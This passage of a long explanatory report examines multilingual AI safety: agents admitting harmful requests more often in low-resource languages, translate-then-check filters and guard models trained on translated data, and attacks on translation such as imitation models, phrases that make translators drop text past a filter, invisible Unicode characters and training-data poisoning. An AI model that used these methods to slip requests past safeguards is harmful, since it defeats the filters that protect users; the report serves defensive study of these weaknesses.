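
A bad translation could have produced the higher admission rates. If "Open the page with the quiz answers" becomes "Open the page about the quiz", the agent has no reason to refuse. The safeguard then looks weak because the request has become harmless. Marx and Dunaiski suspected an error with the opposite effect.

Nawal and colleagues translated their requests with OpenAI's language models rather than a commercial translation service. Two other models compared each translation with the original and accepted between 86.5 and 100 per cent, depending on the model and the language. A stricter check by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the four lower-resource languages only, accepted between 74 and 97 per cent. In the language with the most rejections, 202 of the 296 requests passed all three checks. On those 202, agents opened the page 23 percentage points more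 often than in English, compared with 27.5 points more often on the full set. Faulty translations therefore seem to explain a small part of the effect.

The researchers also repeated part of the test with a different translation model. The increase in one lower-resource language fell only from 34 to 30 points for the closed-weight models. In Hindi, the increase fell from 4 points to 1, so an effect that small may depend on the translator's wording.

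The researchers could not find suitable native speakers, so none checked the requests. Automated checks can confirm that a translation preserves the original request, but they are less reliable at judging whether it sounds natural, and odd phrasing might change how a model responds.

The harm figures are less certain than the admission figures because they depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Native speakers agreed with its exact ratings for 78 to 85 per cent of a sample of answers in English, Chinese and Hindi. For Igbo and Swahili, the researchers translated a sample of answers into English with two systems, one of them Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, and had GPT-4o judge the translations. It gave the original and both translations the same verdict for 60 to 86 per cent of the answers.

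### The language of the page and of the answer

An agent may also receive an English request and open a page in another language. When the researchers translated only the page, the rate of harmful answers did not rise consistently, and on average it fell by 1 point in the small open-weight models and 3 points in the closed-weight ones. Because the request was in English, most answers were too.

The result changed when the instructions required an answer in the page's language. In cases where the closed-weight models opened the page under both instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 50 to 57 per cent. Almost all of this increase was in Chinese and Hindi, and about half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. The models had read the same page in both cases, so something about writing in another language made them less likely to refuse. For the library,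 this suggests that a rule to answer readers in their own language needs more testing than the foreign teaching notes. This applies to openly harmful pages, while pages with hidden instructions and hostile translation tools are different dangers.

### Why smaller and larger models behave differently

The smallest models opened the page for 92 per cent of harmful requests in the lower-resource languages, but their answers were harmful less often than in English. To investigate this, Nawal and colleagues asked each model, without tools, to summarise the requests in English. The small models identified the aim of 99 per cent of the English requests but only 10 to 48 per cent of those in the four lower-resource languages. The larger open-weight and closed-weight models identified between 60 and 95 per cent.

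An automated review of the harmless answers points to the same explanation. The small models were less able to help in the lower-resource languages than in English, but no more likely to refuse. Genuine refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers, while failures to produce anything usable rose from 8 to 22 per cent. In the closed-weight models, which understood most of the requests, refusals fell from 48 to 32 per cent of all answers, and harmful answers mostly replaced them.

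This fits mismatched generalisation. It means that a developer who makes a small model better at a language could make it give more harmful answers without weakening its safety training.

The results don't fully fit this explanation. In the closed-weight models, harmful answers rose at least as much on requests the models had failed to summarise correctly as on those they had understood. This may be because the English page supplied the dangerous content, which a model could pass on without fully understanding the question. Size may not be the cause of the differences between the groups either, because the groups also differ in training and in the filters their companies apply. The two models in the middle group were similar in size, but one of them accounted for most of that group's rise in harmful answers.

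### Changes that helped and changes that did not

The researchers tried simple remedies on the four small models, adding a safety warning to the instructions and a ban on harmful uses to the tool's description. Together, these changes lowered the average rate at which the models opened the page from 68 to 56 per cent. The warning alone made one model open it more often, in 82 per cent of cases instead of 67.

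Translating the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into the user's language made the closed-weight models open the page for more of the harmful requests, an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points. A company would normally make this change when adapting its product for a foreign market, so it should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

Translating requests into English before the agent decided was more effective where the gap with English was largest. In the language with the largest gap, translation lowered the closed-weight models' admission rate from 73 to 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the original English requests. The share of requests that ended in a harmful answer fell from 55 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in English. Translation therefore removed about two thirds of the gap on both measures. In Chinese, where the gap was small, it did not lower the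 admission rate.

### Results for the newest models

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic reported testing it with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and finding minimal differences between the languages. This is useful evidence about widely used languages, but none of the seven counts as low-resource by the threshold that Deng and colleagues used.

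The main findings for later models concern harmful requests in general. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gives harmless answers to single harmful requests at a high rate, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 gives undesirable answers to such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when it acts as an agent and when it responds to difficult requests from real use and from people hired to attack it.

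None of these findings gives a result for a low-resource language, and an overall figure could easily hide a weakness in one. If 2 per cent of a company's test requests were in languages where the model gave harmful answers 35 per cent of the time, those failures would add only 0.7 percentage points to the model's overall rate of harmful answers.

Independent researchers have tested recent models in more languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes a January evaluation of seven models that included tests in 18 languages. But GPT-5.2 already has several successors, and *AIR-BENCH Live*, which includes newer models, covers only four languages. The weaknesses that the agent study found in 2025 models may or may not persist in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. To find out, testers would have to count refusals separately from failures to understand,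 since both count as safe in a single rate of harmless answers.

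## Safety filters that depend on translation

A company that builds on someone else's language model usually can't change the model's refusal training, but it can put a filter in front of the model. If its users write in many languages, it can choose between two main designs. In translate-then-check, the system translates each message into English and an English filter classifies the result. A multilingual guard model classifies the message in its original language. This second design also depends on machine translation, because developers usually train multilingual guard models on safety examples machine-translated from English. A translation error affects one message in the first design, but in the second it can affect what the guard model learns.

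### How translate-then-check works

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a safety system in which one program detects the language of each message. English messages go straight to the filter, and a translation model translates all others into English first. The filter, a language model with three billion parameters, writes a short assessment of the English text, labels it safe or unsafe, and identifies the kind of harm.

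The translation model originally covered about 50 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan extended it to 132 by training it further on texts translated by Google's translation service. They included many harmful texts because they suspected that ordinary translation models were trained on too little harmful language to translate it well.

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested the system on 500 texts translated into the 132 languages. The filter labelled 97.2 per cent of the texts correctly in English but only 70.4 per cent across all the languages. Since the filter was the same in both cases, nearly all of that difference must come from translation. Each text was translated into the test language and then back into English before it reached the filter, and either step could have lost the meaning. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to failures of their own translation model,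 whose average BLEU score was 39.7 in the languages it had originally covered and 19.1 in the new ones. They describe the system as a proof of concept and the translator as an additional point of failure.

### How the meaning gets lost

A translation can keep the basic meaning of a message but soften its tone. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, had GPT-4o mini translate online posts from Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, into three other languages. People rated how well the translations preserved meaning and tone on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil. The raters found that many Tamil versions had softer insults and politer words than the original, even where the basic meaning was right.

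Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they gave even the human reference versions just 3.30. The study also translated out of Singlish and not into English, so it doesn't measure how often an English filter would miss something. But it does show how a filter could fail, because a translator could turn "Give me the answer, you useless machine" into "Please give me the answer" and remove the insult that a filter for abusive messages would need to detect.

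A language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate a message. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, declined to translate some toxic messages. The filter then receives the refusal, which contains nothing harmful, instead of the message. An operator could treat every refusal as a warning sign, but would then block harmless messages that the translator refuses by mistake.

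The Meta researchers reduced the problem by training the model further on translation. In a sample checked by people, the retrained model translated every message that the original had refused. Detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but the retraining could make it worse in languages with little text.

Some inputs make a translator leave out part of the text, and a translator based on a language model may answer a question instead of translating it. In either case, the filter does not receive the full message.

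Messages that mix languages are hard to translate because a translation model normally handles one source language at a time. X-Guard checks for such messages and translates them piece by piece. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested this with 100 mixed-language messages, half of which contained a harmful question among harmless ones. X-Guard labelled 83 per cent correctly, compared with 62 per cent for Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The comparison favours X-Guard because its developers designed it for this pattern and Llama Guard 3 officially supports none of the five languages in the test.

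Even when the translation is good, the filter and the chatbot receive different texts unless the operator also sends the translation to the chatbot. Sending it can also make the chatbot's own safeguards work better, as Nawal and colleagues found with agents, but it exposes honest users to the translator's mistakes.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the library puts translate-then-check in front of its quiz chatbot. Its translator preserves the unsafe meaning of a message, here a request for a quiz answer, in 93 per cent of cases, and its English filter catches 90 per cent of those. All the figures in this example are assumptions. If the filter never catches a message whose meaning the translator has lost, the share caught is

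0.93 × 0.90 = 0.837

or about 84 per cent. Of 100 requests for answers, the translator loses about 7 and the filter misses about 9 of the rest. A perfect filter would raise the result only to 93 per cent, because it cannot recover what the translator has lost.

The library could also check the original message with a multilingual guard model. Suppose that this second check catches 60 per cent of the requests for answers. Suppose also that the check on the translation wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless messages and the check on the original 3 per cent. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the results are:

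| Block a message when | Requests for answers caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The check on the translation flags it | 84% | 2% |
| The check on the original flags it | 60% | 3% |
| Either check flags it | 93% | 4.9% |
| Both checks flag it | 50% | 0.06% |

The third row is 1 minus the product of the two checks' miss rates: 1 − (1 − 0.837) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.93. In this calculation, the second check is rather weak but still catches 60% of what the first one misses.

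The benefit depends on the two checks failing independently. If the second check caught only requests that the first had already caught, the total would stay at 84 per cent. The checks are likely to miss some of the same requests, because a language with little text is hard for both translators and guard models. If the library trained its guard model on output from the same translator, the two checks might also share some of that translator's mistakes.

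Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare the unwanted requests are. If 100 of 10,000 daily messages ask for a quiz answer, the second check catches about 10 more of them but raises the number of harmless messages blocked from 198 to 489. That would not be worthwhile for a children's quiz, but it might be for a system where a single missed request could do serious harm, particularly if flagged messages went to a person for review instead of being rejected automatically.

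The second check adds little delay because it can run on the original message during translation. If translation takes 100 milliseconds and each check takes 50, the check on the original finishes after 50 milliseconds and the check on the translation after 150. Most of the delay comes from translation, which takes longer if the library uses a language model as its translator. The second check does require more computation, since two filters now process every message.

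### Guard models trained on translated examples

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, explain how a team at NVIDIA turned an English collection of safety examples into training data for nine languages. The process had four steps:

1. A language model separated examples tied to a particular culture, such as jokes about a local group, from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
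2. A second model rewrote the culture-bound examples in English for each target region, changing names, food, festivals and other details. Four models then voted on whether each new version was safe, and the team kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.
3. Google Translate translated the examples into eight languages. The team chose it because it had done best in their own comparison and because, unlike translators based on language models, it did not refuse harmful samples.
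4. The team translated each example back into English and had an English guard model label both the original and the returned version. If the two labels differed, they discarded the example. A language model also rated the quality of the translations, and the team removed the worst.

The check in the fourth step compares safety labels, so it ignores small differences in wording unless they change the label. Joshi and colleagues reasoned that a translation with minor errors is still useful for training if it has the right label, while a harmful example that has become harmless would train the model incorrectly. If "May I have the answer?" came back as "May I have a reply?", the library's guard model would label the two differently and the check would discard the example. Like any check that uses round-trip translation, it can reject a good translation or miss a bad one.

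The finished collection has 386,661 examples, including attempts to get past safeguards. The team used it to give Llama 3.1 8B further training as a guard model. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that really are harmful (precision, *P*) with the share of harmful messages that the filter flags (recall, *R*):

F1 = 100 × 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect filter scores 100. A filter that flagged everything would still score 67 on a test in which half the messages were harmful, so a score in the sixties can be worse than it looks. These are the averages over eight tests in up to nine languages:

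| Guard model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's earlier model, trained on English | 64.2 |
| CultureGuard with translated examples only | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation as well | 82.8 |
| With added attacks on safeguards | 83.1 |
| With quality filtering, the final version | 84.2 |
| PolyGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model | 83.1 |

About 17 of the 20 points of improvement came from having translated examples, and cultural adaptation added about 1 point. Adaptation could plausibly help, since Zhang and colleagues found that some requests were unusually effective in one language even when the translation was perfect, which native speakers partly attributed to culture-specific concepts. But the adaptation was sometimes superficial, and the rewriting model returned some examples unchanged.

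CultureGuard's final version also leads PolyGuard by only 1 point. Each model did better on both parts of its own developers' test, but CultureGuard led on all four tests from other teams, which is more convincing.

*CREST* describes a much smaller guard model, from the company Repello AI, that relies on similarities between languages. Its developers translated the MultiJail requests into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a language model trained on text in all 100. XLM-R converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences from related languages get similar lists. The developers averaged the lists for each language and used the averages to sort the languages into eight groups. They then chose 13 languages with plenty of text, one or two from each group, and trained XLM-R as a guard model on about 30,000 safety examples translated into those languages.

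As expected, the training largely carried over to the other languages in each group. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on tests in Sindhi, slightly better than the 85.6 of a version trained on Sindhi. The larger of the two finished models averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages that were not in its training data.

However, CREST's developers used machine translation to produce these non-English tests as well as the training data. If a translator makes the same mistakes in both, a guard model can score well on text that no native speaker would write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally gathered examples, the larger CREST model scored only 56.8 and PolyGuard 75.7. The developers see this as a sign of the limits of translated data. That may be part of the reason, but the smaller CREST model scored 69.4 with the same training data,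 so translation can't explain the whole result. CREST's main advantage is speed, and its developers say it labels text more than ten times as fast as large guard models do.

Translated training data can also lead a guard model to flag text because of its language. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an early version of that guard model was trained on translations of harmful examples only. Most of the non-Latin text in its training data was therefore harmful, and the model learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged harmless sentences in other scripts with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then balanced safe and unsafe examples in every language. The library would likewise need to translate ordinary questions about books as well as the requests for answers, or its guard model might block foreign readers whatever they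 wrote.

### Which design catches more

The Meta study compared the two designs on posts in 17 languages, all written by people and labelled by people as toxic or harmless. It measured each system by its AUC, the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Translating first gave better results in 13 of 16 languages when the competing classifier had not been trained on the same kind of posts, but in only 3 of 7 when it had. The comparison set the best combination of translator and English classifier against the best classifier for the original language, which gave the translation design more chances to do well. With one fixed multilingual classifier, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

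The advantage of translation over this classifier grew with the quality of the translator and the amount of text available in the language, so translation helped least in the languages where chatbots are also often weakest. Translating first still worked better than asking a general language model to judge the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B as both translator and judge, it worked better in 6 of 7 low-resource languages, probably because the model could translate these languages better than it could judge toxicity in them.

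These results are for toxic posts and fairly small classifiers, so they may not apply to harmful requests and current guard models. X-Guard's results are closer to that case, but mixed. It was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in four of the seven non-English languages that Llama Guard 3 supports, and less accurate in the other three. In Hindi, X-Guard labelled 85 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 73 per cent for Llama Guard 3, but in French the figures were 70 and 87 per cent.

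An operator should probably start with a guard model trained for its users' language and kind of message, if it has one. If no such model exists, translating messages and then checking them is reasonable, provided the translator handles the language well. Neither approach is safe without testing on real messages in that language.

### Stated coverage and measured performance

Developers of filters usually state how many languages they cover, but these numbers do not all mean the same thing.

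| Filter | Stated languages | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's commercial text filters | 8 | Languages in which Microsoft trained and tested them |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | Languages that Meta supports |
| CultureGuard | 9, or "over 20" | 9 in training, the others by transfer |
| PolyGuard | 17 | Languages in training |
| CREST | 100 | 13 in training, the others by transfer |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | Coverage reported by its developers |
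| X-Guard | 132 | Languages its translator covers, with an English filter |

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models from two of these families: PolyGuard, and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard. Both families' developers had relied heavily on safety data machine-translated from English.

The test used short statements in 11 languages, written or checked by native-speaking experts. Some were hateful without containing any slur, swear word or open insult. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to reject it. A filter that relies on particular words will tend to miss the first kind and flag the second.

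| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% missed, 41% wrongly flagged | 9% missed, 26% wrongly flagged | 1% missed, 61% wrongly flagged |
| Eight other languages | 19–42% missed, 40–50% wrongly flagged | 9–24% missed, 23–31% wrongly flagged | 1–6% missed, 59–65% wrongly flagged |
| Arabic | 50% missed, 43% wrongly flagged | 63% missed, 29% wrongly flagged | 16% missed, 69% wrongly flagged |
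| Hindi in Latin letters | 72% missed, 23% wrongly flagged | 77% missed, 20% wrongly flagged | 40% missed, 57% wrongly flagged |

The models did much worse in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it online. Both languages are among the 17 in PolyGuard's training, but guard models may have learned little about Hindi in Latin letters. All three models had an AUC of 0.54 on it, so they could barely tell hateful statements from harmless ones. Individual native speakers were right about 92 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of statement, so the task was not too hard.

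A larger model did not solve the problem. The average AUC in the nine better-served languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one, but the figures for Arabic and Hindi hardly changed. The Hindi results also show why an operator needs to know both error rates. All three models missed a lot of hate in Hindi, but they also wrongly flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, so their treatment of Hindi would look fair to an operator who saw only the false-positive rate.

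Sabadin and colleagues chose harmless statements that are easy to mistake for hate, so the false-alarm rates are not estimates for everyday messages. They also used the models outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. The differences between languages are more informative than the rates, but they are imprecise because the hateful statements in each language came from only about 20 sentence patterns. None of the 11 languages is truly low-resource, so the test may understate the problem in languages that are.

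All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that makes systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and they declare an interest in the approach that the paper recommends. This is a reason to be cautious about their argument that filters should judge what a message does rather than which words it uses, which the experiment did not test. Their interest matters less for the measurements, because the researchers used public test sets and open models and released their code.

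### Working back from the answer

In translation work, back-translation means translating a text back into its original language, as the CultureGuard team did to check labels. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) uses the same word for a defence that works out from a chatbot's answer what the user probably asked, which needn't involve a second language.

The system holds back the chatbot's answer while a second model infers a request that could have led to it. The system then puts this inferred request to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses, the user receives a refusal instead of the original answer.

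The method is meant to remove any trick in the original request. An attacker chooses the wording of *S*, but *S*′ comes from the chatbot's reply. Suppose a child asks the library's chatbot for a bedtime story about question four, and the chatbot writes "The lantern is under the old bridge." The inferred request might be "Where is the lantern?", which the chatbot has learned to decline.

When the request has been translated, the defence's success depends heavily on the language of *S*′. If the chatbot answers in the child's language and the second model writes *S*′ in that language too, the chatbot may fail to refuse for the same reason as before. The defence is more likely to work if the second model writes *S*′ in English, where refusal training is usually strongest. In both cases, the second model has to understand the answer well enough to infer the right request.

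The method also requires up to two more language model steps after the answer is ready, so it is slower than a filter that checks the request while the chatbot is starting work. It can also block honest users. A reader who asks for a summary of the chapter may get an answer that mentions the lantern and the bridge. If the second model infers a quiz question from that answer, the reader receives a refusal even though they never asked that question.

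## Inputs crafted to make a translation model fail

A translator in front of a safety filter can lose part of a message by accident, but people can also write inputs designed to make it fail. Several research groups did this to commercial translation services between 2020 and 2023. Unlike prompt injection, these attacks don't depend on the model following an instruction in the text, so they can work even on older NMT models.

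In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song of the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the Google, Bing and Systran translation systems. They couldn't see inside the models, so they trained copies, searched for inputs that made the copies fail, and tried those inputs on the originals.

### Copying a service from its answers

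To build an imitation model of a translation service, an outsider collects sentences in one language, sends each to the service and stores the translation. They then train an ordinary translation model on the pairs, as if a human had translated the sentences. Developers often use the same method to turn their own large models into smaller, faster ones. The outsider's task is harder because they don't have the original training data and see only the final translation, not the probabilities the model gave to other wordings.

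Wallace and colleagues trained copies of their own German-to-English model, using different sentences, a different network design, or both. The copies performed almost as well as the original, scoring between 33.8 and 34.2 BLEU compared with its 34.6, although those trained on different sentences used three times as much data. A copy trained on the same sentences as the original learned faster than the original had. The researchers suspect that machine translations are simpler than human ones and therefore easier to learn from.

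They then sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the three commercial services and trained a copy of each.

| English to German, BLEU | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News, copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Recorded talks, service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Recorded talks, copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

Wallace and colleagues report that the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text. The method also worked for Nepali, which has much less text available. On Nepali-to-English translation, Google scored 22.1 and the copy 22.0, while the best publicly available system scored 15.1.

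They estimated that the data for an English-to-German copy could cost as little as $10 if the copier used a service's free web page and the service didn't limit the number of requests. Collecting the data this way would take about 6,200 hours on the cheapest rented computers. Through the paid interfaces, the same sentences would have cost $6,000 at Bing and $12,803 at Google. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy. Even the highest is far less than the millions of dollars that a company may spend on developing such a model.

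### Why weaknesses carry over

Anyone with a copy of a translation model can use its parameters to calculate how replacing each word of an input would push the translation towards a chosen error. They can then make the most promising change and repeat the process until the error appears. Outsiders can't make this calculation for a translation service, because it shows them only the finished translation.

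An error found in the copy may also occur in the original because the copy has learned the original's particular way of translating as well as the language. Wallace and colleagues measured how similar two systems were by computing the BLEU score of one's output against the other's. Two models with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, scored 62.1 against each other. In the same trial, a copy scored 69.7 against its original, so it resembled the original more closely than a second model trained on the same data did. The copies of the commercial services scored between 65.6 and 69.0 against their originals, on a different set of sentences.

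Many translation models share some weaknesses. Attacks developed on a model trained only on public data worked on Google 8.8 per cent of the time, about half the rate for attacks developed on the copy. Preventing copying would therefore reduce these attacks but not stop them.

### Four kinds of failure

Wallace and colleagues produced four kinds of error, all of which still worked on the live services in April 2020:

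- *A changed fact.* After a small edit to a message about dangerous heat, Google's German translation gave a temperature of over 100 °F as 22 °C.
- *Nonsense that becomes offensive.* A string of garbled words, which an English reader would ignore, came out as a clear threat in German.
- *General breakdown.* A phrase added to any input made the translation incorrect or meaningless.
- *A dropped ending.* A different phrase disappeared from the translation, along with everything that followed it.

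The first two kinds need a new search for each sentence. The researchers tested them on 200 news sentences. For the changed fact, they tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. For the nonsense, they replaced as many words of the input as they could without altering the translation. Each "overall" row is the product of the two rates above it.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
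| Changed fact: worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77% |
| Carried over to the service | 22% | 12% | 23% |
| Overall | 19% | 10% | 18% |
| Nonsense: worked on the copy | 88% | 90.5% | 91% |
| Carried over to the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11% |
| Overall | 15% | 13% | 10% |

An overall rate of 10 to 19 per cent is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can test each input on the service first and use only those that work. The changes were easy to see. In the successful attacks on the copies, about a third of the words or word parts were replaced in the nonsense inputs, and about a tenth in the inputs that changed facts.

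Each of the other two kinds of attack adds one fixed phrase to every input. When Wallace and colleagues tested the first on Systran, the new translations scored 5.5 BLEU against Systran's translations of the original sentences. Random additions of the same length left the score at about 60, so the particular phrase caused most of the damage. In the second attack, Bing's translations omitted the ending of 76 out of 100 inputs. These inputs combined ten openings with ten endings, so the figure comes from a narrow range of sentences. The researchers reported that all three services were vulnerable to the different kinds of attack, but they measured each of these two on only one service.

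Translation systems also make such mistakes without an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention a person who was arrested after Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". With the copy, an attacker can search systematically for inputs that cause errors.

### What a dropped ending does to a filter

Suppose the library uses translate-then-check, and a child writes in another language. The child asks when the library opens, adds a phrase that makes the translator stop translating, and then asks for the answer to question four. The English translation contains only the question about opening hours, so the filter lets the message through. The chatbot receives the whole original message and may answer both questions.

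In the earlier calculation, the library's filter caught 90 per cent of the requests that survived translation, or 84 per cent overall. If every request for an answer used the phrase and 76 per cent lost their endings, the filter would catch

0.24 × 0.90 ≈ 0.22

or 22 per cent. A perfect filter would still miss the 76 per cent that it never saw. With the second check on the original message, which catches 60 per cent, the total would be 1 − (1 − 0.216) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.69, provided the two checks fail independently and the added phrase doesn't confuse the second one. The check that looked weaker would then provide most of the protection.

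If the library sent the chatbot the English translation instead of the original, the dropped request would never reach it. The library could also hold back any message whose translation is much shorter than expected. Wallace and colleagues suggest using a language model to detect ungrammatical input. This might also catch the phrases they found, but in a children's quiz it would flag messages from many children who can't spell.

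Their experiment included no safety filter, and it tested translation from English to German, whereas such a filter needs translation into English. It shows that a commercial translator could reliably lose an ending, but not how often this would have defeated a real filter.

### A defence against copying, and its price

Wallace and colleagues proposed making copying less effective by having a service sometimes return a slightly different translation from its first choice. The service generates 100 alternatives, discards those that differ too much from the first choice, and returns the remaining one that would most mislead a copy.

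It does this by comparing training steps. When a copy learns from a translation, its internal numbers move a little in some direction. Call that movement *g* for the service's first choice and *g*′ for an alternative. The service looks for the alternative with the smallest value of

cos(*g*, *g*′) = (*g* · *g*′) / (|*g*| |*g*′|)

which is 1 if both translations teach the copy the same thing and falls as the directions diverge. As the service can't see the copy, it does the calculation on ten saved versions of a translation model.

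At one setting, the defence lowered the copy's score by 1.8 BLEU points, from 34.5 to 32.7. The service's own score fell by 0.8 points, from 34.6 to 33.8, and this loss of quality would affect every customer. The service would also have to produce and compare 100 extra translations per request. Doing this in parallel limits the delay but not the computation.

The defence also reduced how often attacks carried over, from 38 per cent to between 27 and 32.5 per cent in a test with nonsense inputs, depending on the setting. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5 per cent of such weaknesses, so Wallace and colleagues estimate that the defence prevents 20 to 40 per cent of the extra errors that a copy makes possible. The gain is modest, and they call the method a first step.

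Simpler measures also have limits. A cap on free requests only slows copying, and monitoring for unusual requests may flag honest customers. Deliberate errors that would identify a stolen copy can disappear if the thief trains it further. The researchers told all three companies about the weaknesses, gave them the proposed defence and deleted their copies.

### Characters that people cannot see

An attacker who only wants to spoil a translation doesn't need a copy of the translation model. Digital text can contain invisible characters that the model may still process.

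Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, inserted such characters into 1,094 hateful tweets and had four commercial services translate them from English to Italian. The light version had one invisible character in each negative word, and the heavy version had one between every two letters. The table shows how closely each service's translation matched its translation of the clean tweet, as a median BLEU score. A score of 100 means the characters did not change the translation.

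| Service | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 83 |
| IBM | 100 | 58 |
| Google | 63 | 40 |
| Microsoft | 47 | 34 |

In one case, Google Translate turned a death threat into the Italian for "I love you". Pajola and Conti did not intend that result, and they point out that the method gives an attacker no control over how the text is mistranslated. The method can still hide the original meaning from a moderator who relies on the translation.

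The weakness is in the step before translation, when software converts the text into numbers using a fixed vocabulary. A word containing an invisible character isn't in the vocabulary, so the software may drop the word or replace it with a marker for "unknown". Software that works letter by letter and ignores characters outside its vocabulary is immune. Pajola and Conti confirmed this with small models trained to recognise negative tweets. Invisible characters raised the error rates of two word-based neural networks from between 6 and 7 per cent to about 37 per cent, but did not raise the error rate of a letter-based network that discarded unknown characters.

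Two commercial filters for abusive text also held up fairly well. On the heavy version, the median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Google's Perspective and from 0.99 to 0.86 for Microsoft's Content Moderator. This is another reason to check the original message as well as the translation, since a filter may still recognise abuse that the translation no longer conveys.

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of hidden change to text: invisible characters, letters from another alphabet that look the same, control characters that display text in a different order from how it is stored, and characters that erase their neighbours on the screen. In one example, a reader sees an instruction to pay money into account 1234, but the French translation names account 4321. This is more dangerous than a garbled translation because neither the original nor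 the translation looks wrong.

Boucher and colleagues tested commercial and open systems for translation and other tasks, built by five organisations including Google and Microsoft. All were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of hidden change. One change could noticeably harm a vulnerable model's results, and three were enough to make most models useless.

One defence is to clean the text before translating it. When Pajola and Conti removed the invisible characters from their tweets, a program that measures how negative a text is gave the same results as for the clean versions. They note that normal English sentences don't contain these characters. But Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them to join or separate letters correctly, so a translation service can't delete them in every language. Removing them also leaves lookalike letters in place. Boucher and colleagues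 examined a more thorough method, which turns the text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software, so that the translator receives what a person would see. This takes more computing power and can introduce reading errors.

The library should clean each message once, before it reaches the translator, the filter or the chatbot. If the library cleaned only the filter's copy, the chatbot would again receive a different text from the one the filter had approved.

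### Poisoned training data

Crafted text can also damage a translation model during training. Developers collect much of the training data from websites that publish the same text in two languages, and anyone can put up such a website.

*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied whether false translations on web pages could corrupt a translation model through its training data. In the main example, a German-to-English model learned to translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". The model still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly on their own, and the attack is designed not to affect other sentences, so ordinary quality tests would probably miss it.

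The researchers first tested the software that collects the data. They downloaded 48 pairs of news pages from the UN refugee agency, added sentence pairs with the false translation and ran a widely used program that extracts matching sentences. With a strict quality filter, the program accepted 35 per cent of the false pairs and 42 per cent of correct pairs added in the same way. The program checks whether two sentences look like translations of each other, and a pair with one wrong word still looks mostly correct.

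The attack needed very few false pairs. It succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time when 32 of 200,000 training pairs, or 0.016 per cent, were false. For systems trained on tens of millions of pairs, Xu and colleagues report success rates of over 50 per cent with as little as 0.006 per cent of the data poisoned, which would be 1,800 pairs out of 30 million. They also give a higher figure of 0.1 per cent, or 30,000 pairs, for a system of that size trained from scratch.

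Rare names, such as those of small companies or local politicians, are easier to attack than common phrases, because the training data also contains many correct translations of common phrases. Developers can therefore protect sensitive names and phrases by adding correct translations of them to the training data. When Xu and colleagues poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data for the second, the attack was ineffective.

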